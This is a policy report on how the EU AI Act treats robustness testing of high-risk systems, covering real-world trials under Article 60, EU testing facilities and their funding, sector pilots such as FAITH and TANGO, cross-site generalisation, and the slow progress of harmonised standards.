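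Requiring consent protects applicants, but it can distort the test result. If 70% of applicants agree, and the software misjudges 5% of them but would have misjudged 12% of those who refused, the test shows an error rate of 5%, while the rate for all applicants is 7.1%. This could happen if people with unusual careers are harder for the software to judge and also more wary of automated sorting. It is also doubtful whether someone who badly needs the job can refuse freely.

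A test limited to six months can collect enough cases to measure a failure rate but may miss some changes in conditions. A clinic that does 50 scans a day collects about 6,000 in that time, enough to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 under one set of conditions. But a recruitment trial from January to June would miss graduates who apply in the autumn, and a hospital trial could miss the replacement of a scanner, which may not happen for a year.

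An employer could also run the software on incoming applications and ignore its rankings. The Act does not say whether this counts as a test in real-world conditions. Arguably it does not, because software whose rankings nobody uses isn't serving its intended purpose, but a cautious company would ask the authority first.

Until this summer, Article 60 covered real-world tests only of Annex III systems. The European Union's Omnibus extended it to Section A products, such as medical devices, whose own rules on trials continue to apply. For Section B products, which include vehicles, aircraft and now machinery, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests. A maker of factory robots may therefore be able to test in one country but not another. Article 60a adopts most of the safeguards in Article 60 but omits the requirement that outputs be reversible, perhaps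 because some outputs, such as a vehicle's braking, cannot be reversed.

Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties on Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027. In the meantime, the CV-sorting company could sell its software without a supervised trial, though it would still have to comply with data protection and discrimination law. A careful employer might insist on a trial, but the company has little reason under the Act to propose one before then.

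### Why the research exemption does not cover these tests

Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* gives the possible consequences for individuals as the reason for requiring safeguards. A fault that would delay a developer by a day in the laboratory may lose an applicant a job in a live trial. Without the exclusion, a company could also use an untested product for years and claim the exemption by describing that use as research.

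Developers who test a high-risk system outside the laboratory have to follow Article 60 or join a sandbox (Wernick and Meding, 2026, *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*). A trial that meets the conditions does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. If a trial breaks the conditions, it might count as one of these, and the developer would then have to meet all the high-risk duties once they apply.

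Article 2(6) contains a separate exemption for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Wernick and Meding read it as covering only use within a research institution or by a direct collaborator. A university hospital that writes diagnostic software only to study it might qualify, but a publicly funded consortium that includes a company hoping to sell the software probably would not. The sentence about real-world tests is in Article 2(8), so a purely scientific trial might fall outside Article 60, although it would still need whatever ethical approval medical research requires.

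### The four facilities

The EU's four testing facilities opened in 2023, each serving a different sector. According to the European Commission, agrifoodTEF tests AI and robots for farming and food, and TEF-Health covers clinical validation, safety and regulatory compliance in healthcare. AI-MATTERS serves manufacturing, and CitCom.ai serves cities, including their energy and transport systems. Each facility is a network of sites, and together they have locations in 16 member states. They accept products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8.

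LNE, France's national testing laboratory, coordinates the French partners in all of these facilities except AI-MATTERS. According to LNE, developers can buy simulations, virtual-reality tests, trials on physical obstacle courses, cybersecurity tests, and evaluations of an algorithm on the laboratory's data. They can also get staff training or help with an evaluation plan.

The subsidy is a discount on the price. To receive it, a customer must be a private, for-profit start-up or small company in the EU with a prototype in the facility's field. The European Court of Auditors said the EU's AI facilities were meant to help small companies free of charge, so some customers may not expect to pay.

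The European Commission's overview, updated in September 2026, lists services and budgets but gives no customer numbers or test results. Futurium's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, a promotional article, says that companies can assess robustness and reliability at the facilities, but it gives no figures either. The most useful figures would be how many products failed a test and how many companies changed their design afterwards. A customer count alone would be less useful because it would include companies that mainly wanted a report to show investors.

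Only the health facility closely matches the Act's high-risk categories, because much diagnostic software needs outside assessment. CitCom.ai could test safety components for power grids or road traffic, which Annex III covers. AI requirements for factory machines will come through machinery law, and much farm software, such as weed-counting programs, is unlikely to be high-risk. None of the four facilities specialises in recruitment, education or credit.

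### One diagnostic system in a facility

An imaginary company with thirty employees makes software that flags bleeding on head CT scans. The software works well at the hospital that supplied the training data, and the company wants to know whether it works at other hospitals.

A partner in TEF-Health checks that the company is eligible and quotes a reduced price. Together they write an evaluation plan with the robustness claim that the software still finds at least 92% of bleeds on scans from three other makes of scanner. The partner then runs the software on scans the company has never seen. It finds 94% of bleeds with the first make and 93% with the second, but only 81% with the third, which produces thicker image slices.

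The company retrains the software on thicker slices, and the partner repeats the test. It uses new scans because the company now knows where the software failed on the old ones and may have corrected it only for those. Next, radiologists work through recorded cases in a mock reading room. Several miss an alarm because it appears behind another window, which no test of the model alone would have revealed.

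No patient has been at risk so far, so the company has not needed approval under Article 60. It would need approval to try the software on patients as they arrive, and would also have to follow the rules on clinical investigations of medical devices.

The company can include the facility's report in its technical documentation. If a notified body has to assess the product, it will read the report, but the Act does not require it to give the report any special weight. The notified body may ask why the target was 92%, or why the plan left out a fourth make of scanner that is common in Poland. If it is not satisfied, it can demand further tests or carry them out itself.

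LNE advertises that its services can lead to CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law. These services can help, but a good report from a testing facility doesn't guarantee the mark. LNE also sells certification. A notified body must be independent of the provider, so an organisation that advises a company on a product should not also act as the notified body that assesses it.

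The results would gain some legal weight if the company were in a sandbox at the same time. Under Article 58, sandboxes should involve testing facilities and direct small companies to them. The authority could then describe the CT tests in its exit report, which a notified body would have to take into account. This is probably the cheapest way to make the facilities more useful for compliance, since Spain already has both a sandbox and testing facilities.

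### €1.5 billion planned, €110.8 million committed

The Commission's 2018 AI plan envisaged €1.5 billion of EU money for testing facilities. The European Court of Auditors reported that the Commission had committed €110.8 million, or about 7% of that sum, by the time of the audit. The other half of the facilities' budgets comes from national governments, other public funds or the facilities' own resources, bringing the total to just over €220 million. This total is about 15% of the sum in the plan, although the plan's figure covered only EU money.

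The Digital Europe Programme, which pays the EU's share, runs from 2021 to 2027, but the auditors counted calls only up to June 2023. By then the Commission had published calls for only 30% of the programme's AI budget, partly because the EU had adopted the programme late. The 7% may therefore reflect delay as well as reduced ambition.

The auditors listed facilities for finance, transport, earth monitoring and security as missing, and the Commission had published no calls for them. A finance facility could have tested credit scoring, which is a high-risk use. CitCom.ai now covers part of transport. The auditors did not list recruitment, so the CV-sorting company would have had no obvious facility to use even if the Commission had set up all the missing ones.

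The four facilities also lost time after their grants began, because construction takes more than a year. The manufacturing facility expected to be fully operational for only three of its five years. At the time of the audit, the facilities had no common catalogue of services, and small companies in countries without a site might not have known about them. The auditors compared this with an American plan for shared AI resources, under which one agency would run all the resources through a single access portal.

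The Commission has since acted on that criticism. A platform called CoordinaTEF now describes the services at all four facilities, so developers no longer have to work out which of dozens of partners to approach.

### Generative AI and the end of the first grants

The Commission plans a funding call for at least one new testing facility for generative AI. *Testing GenAI4EU applications at scale and under real-world conditions*, a summary by the consultancy Tikopro, gives a budget of €10 million, a duration of 24 to 36 months and a deadline in the second quarter of 2027. The facility must have sites in at least three countries, serve several sectors, including healthcare and manufacturing, and ensure that the products it validates comply with the AI Act where the Act applies.

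If the Commission takes the maximum eight months to choose a winner and sign the grant, the project will start between December 2027 and February 2028, when the duties for Annex III systems begin. The manufacturing facility needed about two years to become fully operational. A new facility that took as long would be ready when a 24-month grant ran out. The new project may be faster, since testing software requires fewer buildings than testing factory robots, and existing facilities may apply.

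The existing facilities have a similar problem with timing. A five-year grant that began in 2023 ends between late 2027 and late 2028. Demand for tests should rise in those months, as providers prepare for the Annex III duties and then for the duties on medical devices. The Digital Europe Programme also ends in 2027, so any further EU support would have to come from the next long-term budget. The new call could keep some teams together, but its €10 million is less than 5% of what the four facilities have had.

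Without more public money, the facilities would have to close sites or charge full prices. Large manufacturers could probably pay full prices, but it would be harder for the small companies the discount is meant to help.

### Tests by authorities after sale

Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own products, so a market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to test one. An authority that doubts a provider's robustness claim needs data, computing power and people who can repeat the test. It would be wasteful for 27 countries to build this separately. Article 84 of the AI Act therefore requires the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which will test systems for national authorities and give them independent advice. The article does not set a date for the designation.

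In February 2024 the Commission opened a €1.5 million call for a pilot to prepare for future Union testing facilities in AI. According to Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, the winner was to develop a method for testing systems against the Act, try it on some real systems, train officials and contribute to technical standards. The Commission expected a tested set of procedures and tools, training material, and recommendations for a permanent facility.

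Providers could use the same test procedures as the authorities. If the authorities published the robustness test they planned to apply to recruitment software, the CV-sorting company could run it first. The budget for this work was less than 1% of the budget of the four facilities that serve developers.

The call closed in May 2024, but it is unclear whether it led to a grant. The Ideal-ist website lists 29 January 2025 as the signature date, but the site calculated that date from the longest periods the rules allow. The site does not yet import data on Digital Europe Programme projects, so its record also does not show what any pilot produced.

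Member states had until August 2025 to designate their authorities, but many authorities were not ready when the Omnibus was drafted. In its proposal for the Omnibus that November, which the Council of the European Union published, the Commission listed delays in designating authorities and assessment bodies among the problems that could jeopardise the Act. A ministry can designate an authority in a day, but it may need years to recruit people who can test a neural network.

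Understaffed authorities also affect testing before sale. In countries that treat silence as approval, a real-world test can go ahead after 30 days even if the authority hasn't read the plan, which removes a safeguard. Elsewhere, the company has to wait for the authority to respond, and useful testing is held up.

Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may check the AI requirements under their existing status if they have shown the necessary competence. But they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties on those products begin.

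### From readiness level 5 to level 6

Projects under the EU call "Explainable and Robust AI" are due to end at technology readiness level 4 or 5, but the testing facilities accept products from level 6. Closing this nominal gap of one or two levels requires turning a working technology into a prototype.

The work in between is mostly engineering. Suppose a university team has written a program that detects when CT scans differ from the training data. To make a prototype, someone has to connect the program to a hospital's image archive, get permission to use the images, design the warning radiologists will see, and fix the program when the archive changes. Little of this produces papers, so the team has no strong reason to do it after the grant ends. A company might do this work if it knew the program worked in several hospitals, but it would need a prototype to find out.

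The discount rules make the step harder. LNE gives discounts only to private, profit-making companies, so the university would have to pay the full price, set up a company, or find an existing one that wants the program.

The gap is widest for research on natural changes, such as new scanners, because the later calls on software engineering and on attacks fund more mature technology. The planned facility for generative AI may start at a lower technology readiness level than the existing ones. Tikopro's summary describes its customers as having products that already work in the laboratory, which is level 4.

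Researchers often share their work by putting it online for anyone to use. Wernick and Meding argue that this may count as placing a system on the market, even if it is free. The team could then lose the research exemption, and the Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover high-risk systems. Wernick and Meding think the Act uses "commercial" broadly enough to include professional research, so a university that publishes code could be engaged in commercial activity. They suggest publishing only the trained model, since the high-risk duties apply to systems. That may reduce the legal risk, but it leaves even more engineering for anyone who wants a prototype.

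They also think enforcement against universities is unlikely. The greater danger for now is probably that university lawyers will advise against publishing code, which would prevent companies from turning it into products that a facility could test.

Teams developing methods for testing robustness could skip much of this engineering. A team with a level-4 method for testing robustness to a change of scanner doesn't need its own product, because a facility already receives other companies' products at levels 6 to 8. With those companies' consent, the team could try its method on ten of the products and record whether it found faults that the usual tests missed. LNE lists developing test methods among the facilities' aims, but its discount applies to tests of a customer's product, so work on the method would need a separate grant.

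## Pilot projects in high-risk sectors

A sector pilot takes place in a real setting, such as a hospital ward, rather than in a testing facility's imitation of one. Staff use the AI system in their own work while researchers record what happens.

### What a pilot adds to a benchmark

A benchmark tests a system without the people who will use it. Suppose software finds 90% of bleeds in a benchmark of CT scans. In a pilot, radiologists act on only 70% of its correct alarms, because the rest arrive after they have moved on to the next patient. The software therefore leads to action on 63% of bleeds (0.9 × 0.7), which the benchmark alone could not have shown. A pilot also exposes the system to inputs that nobody thought to include in the benchmark, such as scans filed under the wrong patient.

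Pilots are worse than benchmarks at measuring rare failures, because they produce fewer cases and often nobody knows the right answer. An employer, for example, never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job. A pilot also needs a comparison group, such as hospital wards that don't use the AI system. Otherwise, the hospital might credit the system with an improvement that came from hiring more radiologists.

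### The 2023 call for large-scale pilots

The main EU call for pilot projects on trustworthy AI opened in December 2022 and closed in March 2023. Ideal-ist's *Large Scale pilots on trustworthy AI data and robotics* gives its budget as €24 million, enough for three grants of €8 million. Projects should start at technology readiness levels 3 to 5 and finish at 6 or 7. The call therefore funds much of the engineering needed to turn a research result into a prototype that a testing facility would accept.

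*Large Scale pilots on trustworthy AI data and robotics*, listed on CORDIS, calls for tests of robustness, performance and reliability "in real-world scenarios and on concrete use cases". Applicants for funding had to involve end users, present a business case, and build on existing standards or contribute to new ones.

Only seven consortia applied, while 131 competed for the three grants under "Explainable and Robust AI". Perhaps few teams could persuade a hospital or a rail operator to commit before the funding was certain.

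The European Commission's *New Projects in AI, Data and Robotics* (2024) lists the three winning projects. SHEREC's partners are developing robots that cut up old ships and a drone that identifies hazardous materials in them. AI4Work's partners study how to divide work between people and machines, and how to adjust that division according to the machine's level of confidence. They planned six pilots, in logistics, manufacturing, construction, healthcare, education and agriculture. The project is due to end on 31 December 2026. Only FAITH is mainly about how to assess trustworthiness.

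### How FAITH assesses a system

FAITH's partners are trying the same assessment method in seven areas: media, transport, education, underwater robots, wastewater treatment, healthcare and active ageing. If the grant is the expected €8 million, it averages a little over €1.1 million per pilot, including the cost of developing the method.

Seralidou, Kioskli and colleagues (2025), in *AI_TAF*, describe the method's six phases. An assessor first defines the system and its parts. The assessor then estimates how often each threat will occur, how much damage it would do, and how many of the known protective measures are missing. The fifth phase combines these ratings into a risk score, and in the sixth the assessor proposes further measures. The score is:

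risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Threat is rated by likelihood, vulnerability by missing measures, and impact by damage. Multiplying the three ratings gives 20 both for a frequent threat that does little damage (5 × 4 × 1) and for a rare one that does severe damage (1 × 4 × 5). Seralidou and colleagues therefore advise organisations to look at the individual ratings as well as the product.

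The assessor then adjusts the risk level to account for the responsible team. The risk falls by one level if the team scores medium or higher on a questionnaire covering matters such as ethics, collaboration and technical skill, and rises by one level otherwise. An optional further step compares the team with its likely attackers.

This is a reasonable way to set priorities, because a skilled team will catch more faults. But it is weak evidence of robustness, since a classifier makes the same mistakes on noisy images whoever is in charge of it. The vulnerability rating has a similar weakness, because it records whether a protective measure exists and not how well it works.

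The method therefore fits Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, better than Article 15. A provider can use it to identify which threats deserve attention, but not to determine whether 88% accuracy on noisy pictures is enough. Seralidou and colleagues illustrated it with the customer-service chatbot of a small online shop and left trials on high-risk systems to future work.

### Results from the FAITH pilots

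By June 2025, FAITH's partners had defined more than 50 metrics and indicators, set up all seven pilots, and tried their tools in workshops and dry runs, according to CORDIS's *Fostering Artificial Intelligence Trust for Humans*. One tool, TrustGuard, takes an assessor through a checklist, as its Greek developer, ATC, explains in *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework*. Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues (2025) present another in *trustSense*. It measures how ready people are to oversee an AI system, which is relevant to the Act's duty of human oversight. The CORDIS progress report gives no failure rates from the pilots.

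In September 2026, Tsalapati, Giotis and colleagues published an assessment from the media pilot, *Towards a Trustworthy AI Solution for Disinformation Detection*. They applied the first four phases to an application that helps journalists check facts and spot hate speech. In 17 workshops, 75 media professionals rated the damage that different failures would cause. They considered a breach of privacy the most serious, because journalists may enter unpublished investigations into the tool. They also rated unfairness and a loss of accuracy or robustness as high-impact.

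The developers and a risk assessor then relied on their own judgment to estimate the likelihood of each threat, because few records of real incidents exist. They expected malfunctions more than once a year in three of the four components and once every five years in the fourth, which searches a local database of fact-checks. Nobody has yet compared these estimates with what happens when journalists use the tool.

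The team also capped its estimates on the grounds that the application is a low-criticality tool under the AI Act. This is questionable because the Act's categories mostly reflect how much harm a system could do, and people who spread disinformation have a reason to attack a tool that detects it, whatever its legal category.

The application runs on language models hosted by another company. Tsalapati and colleagues reviewed 22 protective measures from a catalogue by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Their most useful finding for other providers is that the developers could not apply 13 of these measures to the models themselves. One of the 13 was ensuring that the model is resilient enough for its environment, which is very close to the requirement in Article 15(4). The developers could secure some of the 13 through agreements with suppliers, but they would have to rely on the supplier's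 assurances about the model's own robustness.

The transport pilot shows that preparing a trial can take a year or more. Leone, Carboni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in the Public Transport Domain*, plan to use cameras on Italian trains to detect rubbish, unattended objects, free seats and safety problems. Onboard computers will process the video, and the system will collect no biometric data. The pilot is to start with about 100 computers, in reserved coaches, and later expand to three areas with more than 10,000 passengers a day. After the first year, they reported only preparations. They had started a legal review, and a partner had found space for the equipment on board and contacted the bodies that must certify it.

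Researchers in Norway are developing models that predict how well a wastewater plant removes nitrogen. SINTEF, the research institute that runs the pilot with the plant's operator, says on its *FAITH* page that the models will be allowed to adjust the treatment, under human oversight, only when they are mature enough. Fundación Valenciaport, a Spanish foundation for port research, will use drones to inspect harbour structures and judge the severity of any damage.

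FAITH's partners intend to publish a trustworthiness report for each of the seven sectors, according to CORDIS's *Building trust in AI from development to deployment*. The project ends on 31 December 2027, four weeks after the duties on Annex III systems begin.

### TANGO and CERTAIN

TANGO, a €7 million Horizon Europe project, concerns decisions that people and AI systems make together. CORDIS lists four uses: supporting women during and after pregnancy, helping surgical teams, assessing loan applications, and advising policymakers on incentives and the distribution of funds. Surgical and credit decisions are much closer to the Act's high-risk uses than fact-checking is.

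The project began in October 2023. According to CORDIS's *It takes two to tango*, by March 2025 the team had drafted a theory of how people and machines come to understand each other, written first versions of its algorithms, and designed a software platform. The four trials were still in design and data collection.

Early studies by the team suggest that people trust an AI system's decisions more when the system seems to have deliberated. A loan officer might therefore accept a wrong recommendation because it looks well considered. TANGO's trials could test this by recording how often users correct the system when it is wrong. This would give a provider more information about human oversight than a survey of users' trust.

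CERTAIN focuses more directly on compliance and certification. *Building Trustworthy AI*, an article from the European Institute of Innovation and Technology, reports that 20 partners in ten countries started the project in January 2025. They are developing guidelines and tools for checking data quality, measuring bias and protecting privacy, with pilots in biometrics, health, energy, human resources, finance and IT. Most of these fields contain high-risk uses, so CERTAIN probably fits the Act better than any of the three projects from the 2023 call. The article promotes the work of a network that takes part in the project, and it gives no results from the pilots.

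### Health research at the European Research Council

The European Research Council (ERC) funds basic research on subjects that scientists choose themselves. Its staff reviewed 238 projects that use AI in health, with a combined budget of €450 million, an average of about €1.9 million each. The projects cover prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the long-term management of disease. The reviewers examined 59 of them more closely and wrote 20 case studies. The council summarises the findings in *ERC report shows frontier AI research can help deliver EU rules* (2026).

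The researchers called for rigorous validation, sound risk management, high-quality data and meaningful human oversight. Validation here means checking that a system works for its intended purpose, ideally on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. According to the summary, long-term funding, regulatory sandboxes and shared centres for AI in science would help. The summary does not report how well any system performed at a second hospital.

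The €450 million is almost 19 times the budget of the 2023 pilots call, but it comes from three research programmes, the first of which began in 2007. It also pays for drug discovery and other work that need not lead to a high-risk system. Still, the comparison suggests that a researcher with an idea for medical AI has had more places to apply for funding than a hospital that wants to try a finished system.

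The number of projects counted depends heavily on the definition used. The European Research Council's *ERC Frontier Research for Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) reports that an earlier review found 1,048 ERC projects that develop, use or study AI in any field. Few of those are likely to have tested a product in a hospital or a workplace.

### The pilots compared with Annex III

The table compares nine EU-funded projects with the eight areas of Annex III and with regulated products. FAITH, AI4Work and SHEREC come from the 2023 call. The EIT article describes TANGO, CERTAIN and MANOLO, whose partners test efficient AI on robots, phones and wearable devices. HaDEA presented AIXPERT and TRUMAN among its projects on trustworthy AI. *AI Your Way* (2025), a policy brief by five projects, credits AI4REALNET with safety mechanisms for critical networks.

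An area is "covered" if at least two projects plan a trial whose purpose probably falls under the Act's description. It is "thin" if only one project does, or if the planned trials are in the right sector but their purpose may not fall under the description.

| Area | Projects with a trial in or near it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | CERTAIN | Thin |
| Critical infrastructure | CERTAIN (energy), AI4REALNET (networks), FAITH (wastewater) | Thin; the systems may not be safety components |
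| Education | FAITH, AI4Work | Thin; the systems may not assess or select pupils |
| Employment | AIXPERT (recruitment), CERTAIN (human resources) | Covered |
| Essential services | TANGO (credit), CERTAIN and TRUMAN (finance) | Covered for credit; no trial for benefit claims or emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | None | Uncovered |
| Migration, asylum and borders | None | Uncovered |
| Justice and democratic processes | None | Uncovered |
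| Medical devices | TANGO, FAITH, CERTAIN, TRUMAN | Covered |
| Other regulated products | SHEREC, AI4Work and MANOLO (robots and machinery) | Covered for machinery; no trial for lifts or toys |

"Covered" refers to plans and does not mean that a trial has produced evidence a provider could use.

The classification is based on short project descriptions, and more detail could change it. CORDIS lists a paper by FAITH researchers on an AI learning companion for science lessons. Such a companion is probably high-risk if it assesses pupils to steer their learning, but probably not if it only answers questions. TANGO's public policy software is meant to advise the people who design the policy. It would fall under essential services if it decided who receives a benefit. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) warned that without further guidance on what counts as high-risk, the Act could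 leave loopholes in practice.

The sample is also very small, since HaDEA (2025) alone manages more than 900 AI-related projects. The nine projects come from general lists of work on trustworthy AI, not from a search of each sector. An empty row therefore means only that none of these nine works in that area, and the EU may well fund others that do.

### Why some areas have few pilots

Health has more pilots than any other area in the table, even though medical records are confidential, as police files and asylum interviews are. Access to data is therefore probably not the only reason other areas have fewer. Hospitals have ethics committees and staff who are used to running trials, which most courts and police forces lack. Access is still a problem in health, and the OECD recommends that the EU speed up the European Health Data Space, a common system for sharing health data for care and research.

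The law also makes some trials difficult. Asylum applicants can hardly feel free to refuse consent to a test proposed by the authority that will decide their case. If police test software without consent, the test must not harm the people concerned, which is hard to guarantee when the software helps choose whom officers search. These conditions, set out in Article 60 of the AI Act, have applied only since August 2026, so they cannot by themselves explain which pilots researchers proposed in 2023. Data protection law, however, already limited what researchers could do.

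The wording of the 2023 call probably played a part. The Commission gave healthcare and better working or living conditions as examples of suitable subjects, and it required a business case. That case is easier to make to investors for a hospital robot that can be sold in ten countries than for a court's project to check whether software summarises evidence correctly.

Some of the missing pilots may be funded under a different programme. Horizon Europe pays for research on policing and border control mainly through its civil security programme, whereas the 2023 pilots call belongs to the programme for digital technology and industry. Security projects may also keep their results confidential. The three empty rows are therefore the least certain part of the table. Filling them in would require checking each civil security project and recording what its system is for.

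### From one hospital to the next

A successful pilot is much more valuable if its result holds elsewhere. In their 2018 study *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. They tested it on new X-rays from the same two systems and on X-rays from a third, where it performed worse.

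The network was tested on how often it gave a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than one without. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect network 1. The result was 0.931 at the two hospitals that had supplied the training data and 0.815 at a third hospital that had not.

One reason was that the network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34% of the X-rays from one training hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Ranking every X-ray from the first hospital above every X-ray from the second, without looking for disease, achieved 0.861. This shortcut doesn't help within a single new hospital. Training on data from several sites can therefore make a system look better without making it more robust.

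Pilot results can also fail to hold at another hospital because the disease is less common there, even if the software works equally well at both. Suppose the software detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of patients without pneumonia. At a hospital where 34% of patients have pneumonia, about 82% of its alarms are correct, but at one where 1% do, only about 8% are, and the staff will soon learn to ignore them. A pilot report from the first hospital that gives only the share of correct alarms would badly mislead the second.

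Recruitment pilots have a similar problem. If the CV-sorting company runs a pilot at a bank, the result depends on who applies to that bank and what its recruiters consider a good candidate. A hospital that hires nurses has different applicants and criteria. In another country, the language and school certificates also differ. The bank's pilot would still show the company how recruiters use the rankings, and that finding may apply to other employers better than the error rate does.

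The number of sites limits what a pilot can prove, no matter how many patients or passengers each site has. If a system works at all n sites, and these are a random sample, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the share of sites where it would fail is below:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system succeeds in all three areas in the second phase of the Italian train pilot, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate across sites is 63%. With seven sites and no failures the limit is 35%, and a tester would need 59 successful sites to bring it down to 5%. These limits assume a random sample, but organisations volunteer for pilots, and those with good equipment and interested staff are more likely to do so. The true failure rate elsewhere is therefore probably higher than in the pilot.

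No funder will pay for 59 hospitals to try every product. It would be cheaper for the pilot team to publish the conditions at each site, such as the make of scanner and how common the disease is, and a short test that the next hospital can run on its own patients before it relies on the software. Even the short test takes some effort, since a hospital where 1% of chest X-rays show pneumonia would have to review about 10,000 to find 100 cases.

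## Technical standards and how they fit together

A short robustness test that one hospital can run on its own patients becomes much more useful if other hospitals and assessors accept it. Technical standards are the usual way to agree on such tests. CEN and CENELEC are responsible for developing the standards for the AI Act. They are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, including Britain. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

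### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The European Commission explained the procedure in February 2026, in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the subjects the standards must cover.
2. Experts appointed by the national standards bodies write a draft in one of JTC 21's working groups. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not write the text.
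3. The Commission compares the draft with a checklist. Among other things, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other testers should be able to reproduce the tests.
4. In a public enquiry, anyone may comment on the draft through a national standards body.
5. The national bodies vote.
6. The Commission assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins only then. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

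Delays led to two changes in late 2025. The standards bodies may now publish an AI standard directly after a positive enquiry vote, without the second vote that normally follows revisions, according to Longterm Wiki. The Commission also moved its checks earlier, to find serious faults before the public enquiry rather than after the final vote.

Employers usually pay for the time experts spend writing standards. A large software company can spare an engineer for three years of meetings, but a forty-person company that sells CV-sorting software probably cannot, even though its competitors will help write the standards its product has to meet.

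### Forty-one months to the first citation

CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request in May 2023, about a year before the EU adopted the Act. Tamponi and colleagues report that the original deadline was 30 April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025.

In February 2025, two months before a deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found basic problems with their level of technical detail, structure, scope and relationship to each other. The Commission later blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* supports that explanation, since it calls for specialists in those two subjects to join the committee.

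JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission ruled this out because the standard differs from the Act in its purpose and its concept of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is mainly about harm to other people.

The committee therefore wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Producing this one harmonised standard took 41 months from the acceptance of the request.

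Adam Leon Smith's commentary on the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, explains that "quality" in EN 18286 means compliance with the provider's duties under the Act. The CV-sorting company can follow the whole standard and gain a presumption that its quality management is adequate, but it still won't know how much its rankings may change when applicants switch templates.

### The missing draft on robustness

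JTC 21 originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in the draft European standard prEN 18229-2. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, referred providers to this draft in its stopgap guide on robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, DIN, still lists the draft under its old title, but the abstract describes a standard on transparency.

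According to DIN, robustness became a separate project on 4 August 2026. The accuracy project started the same day, and DIN lists no draft for either. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, had already gone to public enquiry in May 2026. The logging draft was more than 15 months past its due date.

| Subject | Document | State in early December 2026 |
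|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project since August 2026; no draft listed |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project since August 2026; no draft listed |

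The quality management draft entered public enquiry in October 2025 and took about a year to reach the Official Journal. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to enter enquiry this month for the Commission to cite the standard before the Annex III duties begin in December 2027. That now looks very unlikely. Medical device makers have another eight months, which might be enough.

In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to adopt common specifications instead, but it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance could show a provider which tests the Commission regards as sensible, but following it would not create a presumption of conformity.

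### What the cybersecurity draft requires

CEN's *prEN 18282* sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the attacks listed in Article 15(5). Its testing chapter covers resistance to poisoned data, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model, as well as exercises in which experts combine several attacks.

For adversarial tests, the provider has to identify the relevant attacks and state what it assumes the attacker knows. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which small change to a picture is most likely to cause a mistake, whereas one who sees only the outputs has to search by trial and error. A system might resist 90% of attacks when the attacker sees only the outputs but 40% when the attacker has a copy, so a figure for adversarial robustness means little without these assumptions.

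The draft's acceptance criteria take up less than a page, so they can hardly contain a pass mark for every kind of high-risk system. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible in a field with immature methods, but it also lets a provider choose a weak test, which the Commission's checklist is supposed to prevent.

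The draft clarifies what "model flaws" means in Article 15, a question Nolte and colleagues had raised. It defines a flaw as a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation that someone exploits to compromise the system. An ordinary wrong answer would therefore not usually count. A note to the definition makes this slightly less clear by adding that flaws exist independently of attacks.

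### What ISO/IEC 24029 can measure

The most detailed text on natural changes, such as new scanners or CV templates, comes from outside the EU process. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, are writing a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1 is an overview, which CEN and CENELEC have adopted. Part 2 covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs. In *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*, Britain's standards body, BSI, invited comments on adopting Part 2 in Europe, but Tamponi and colleagues reported in 2025 that this adoption had not yet happened.

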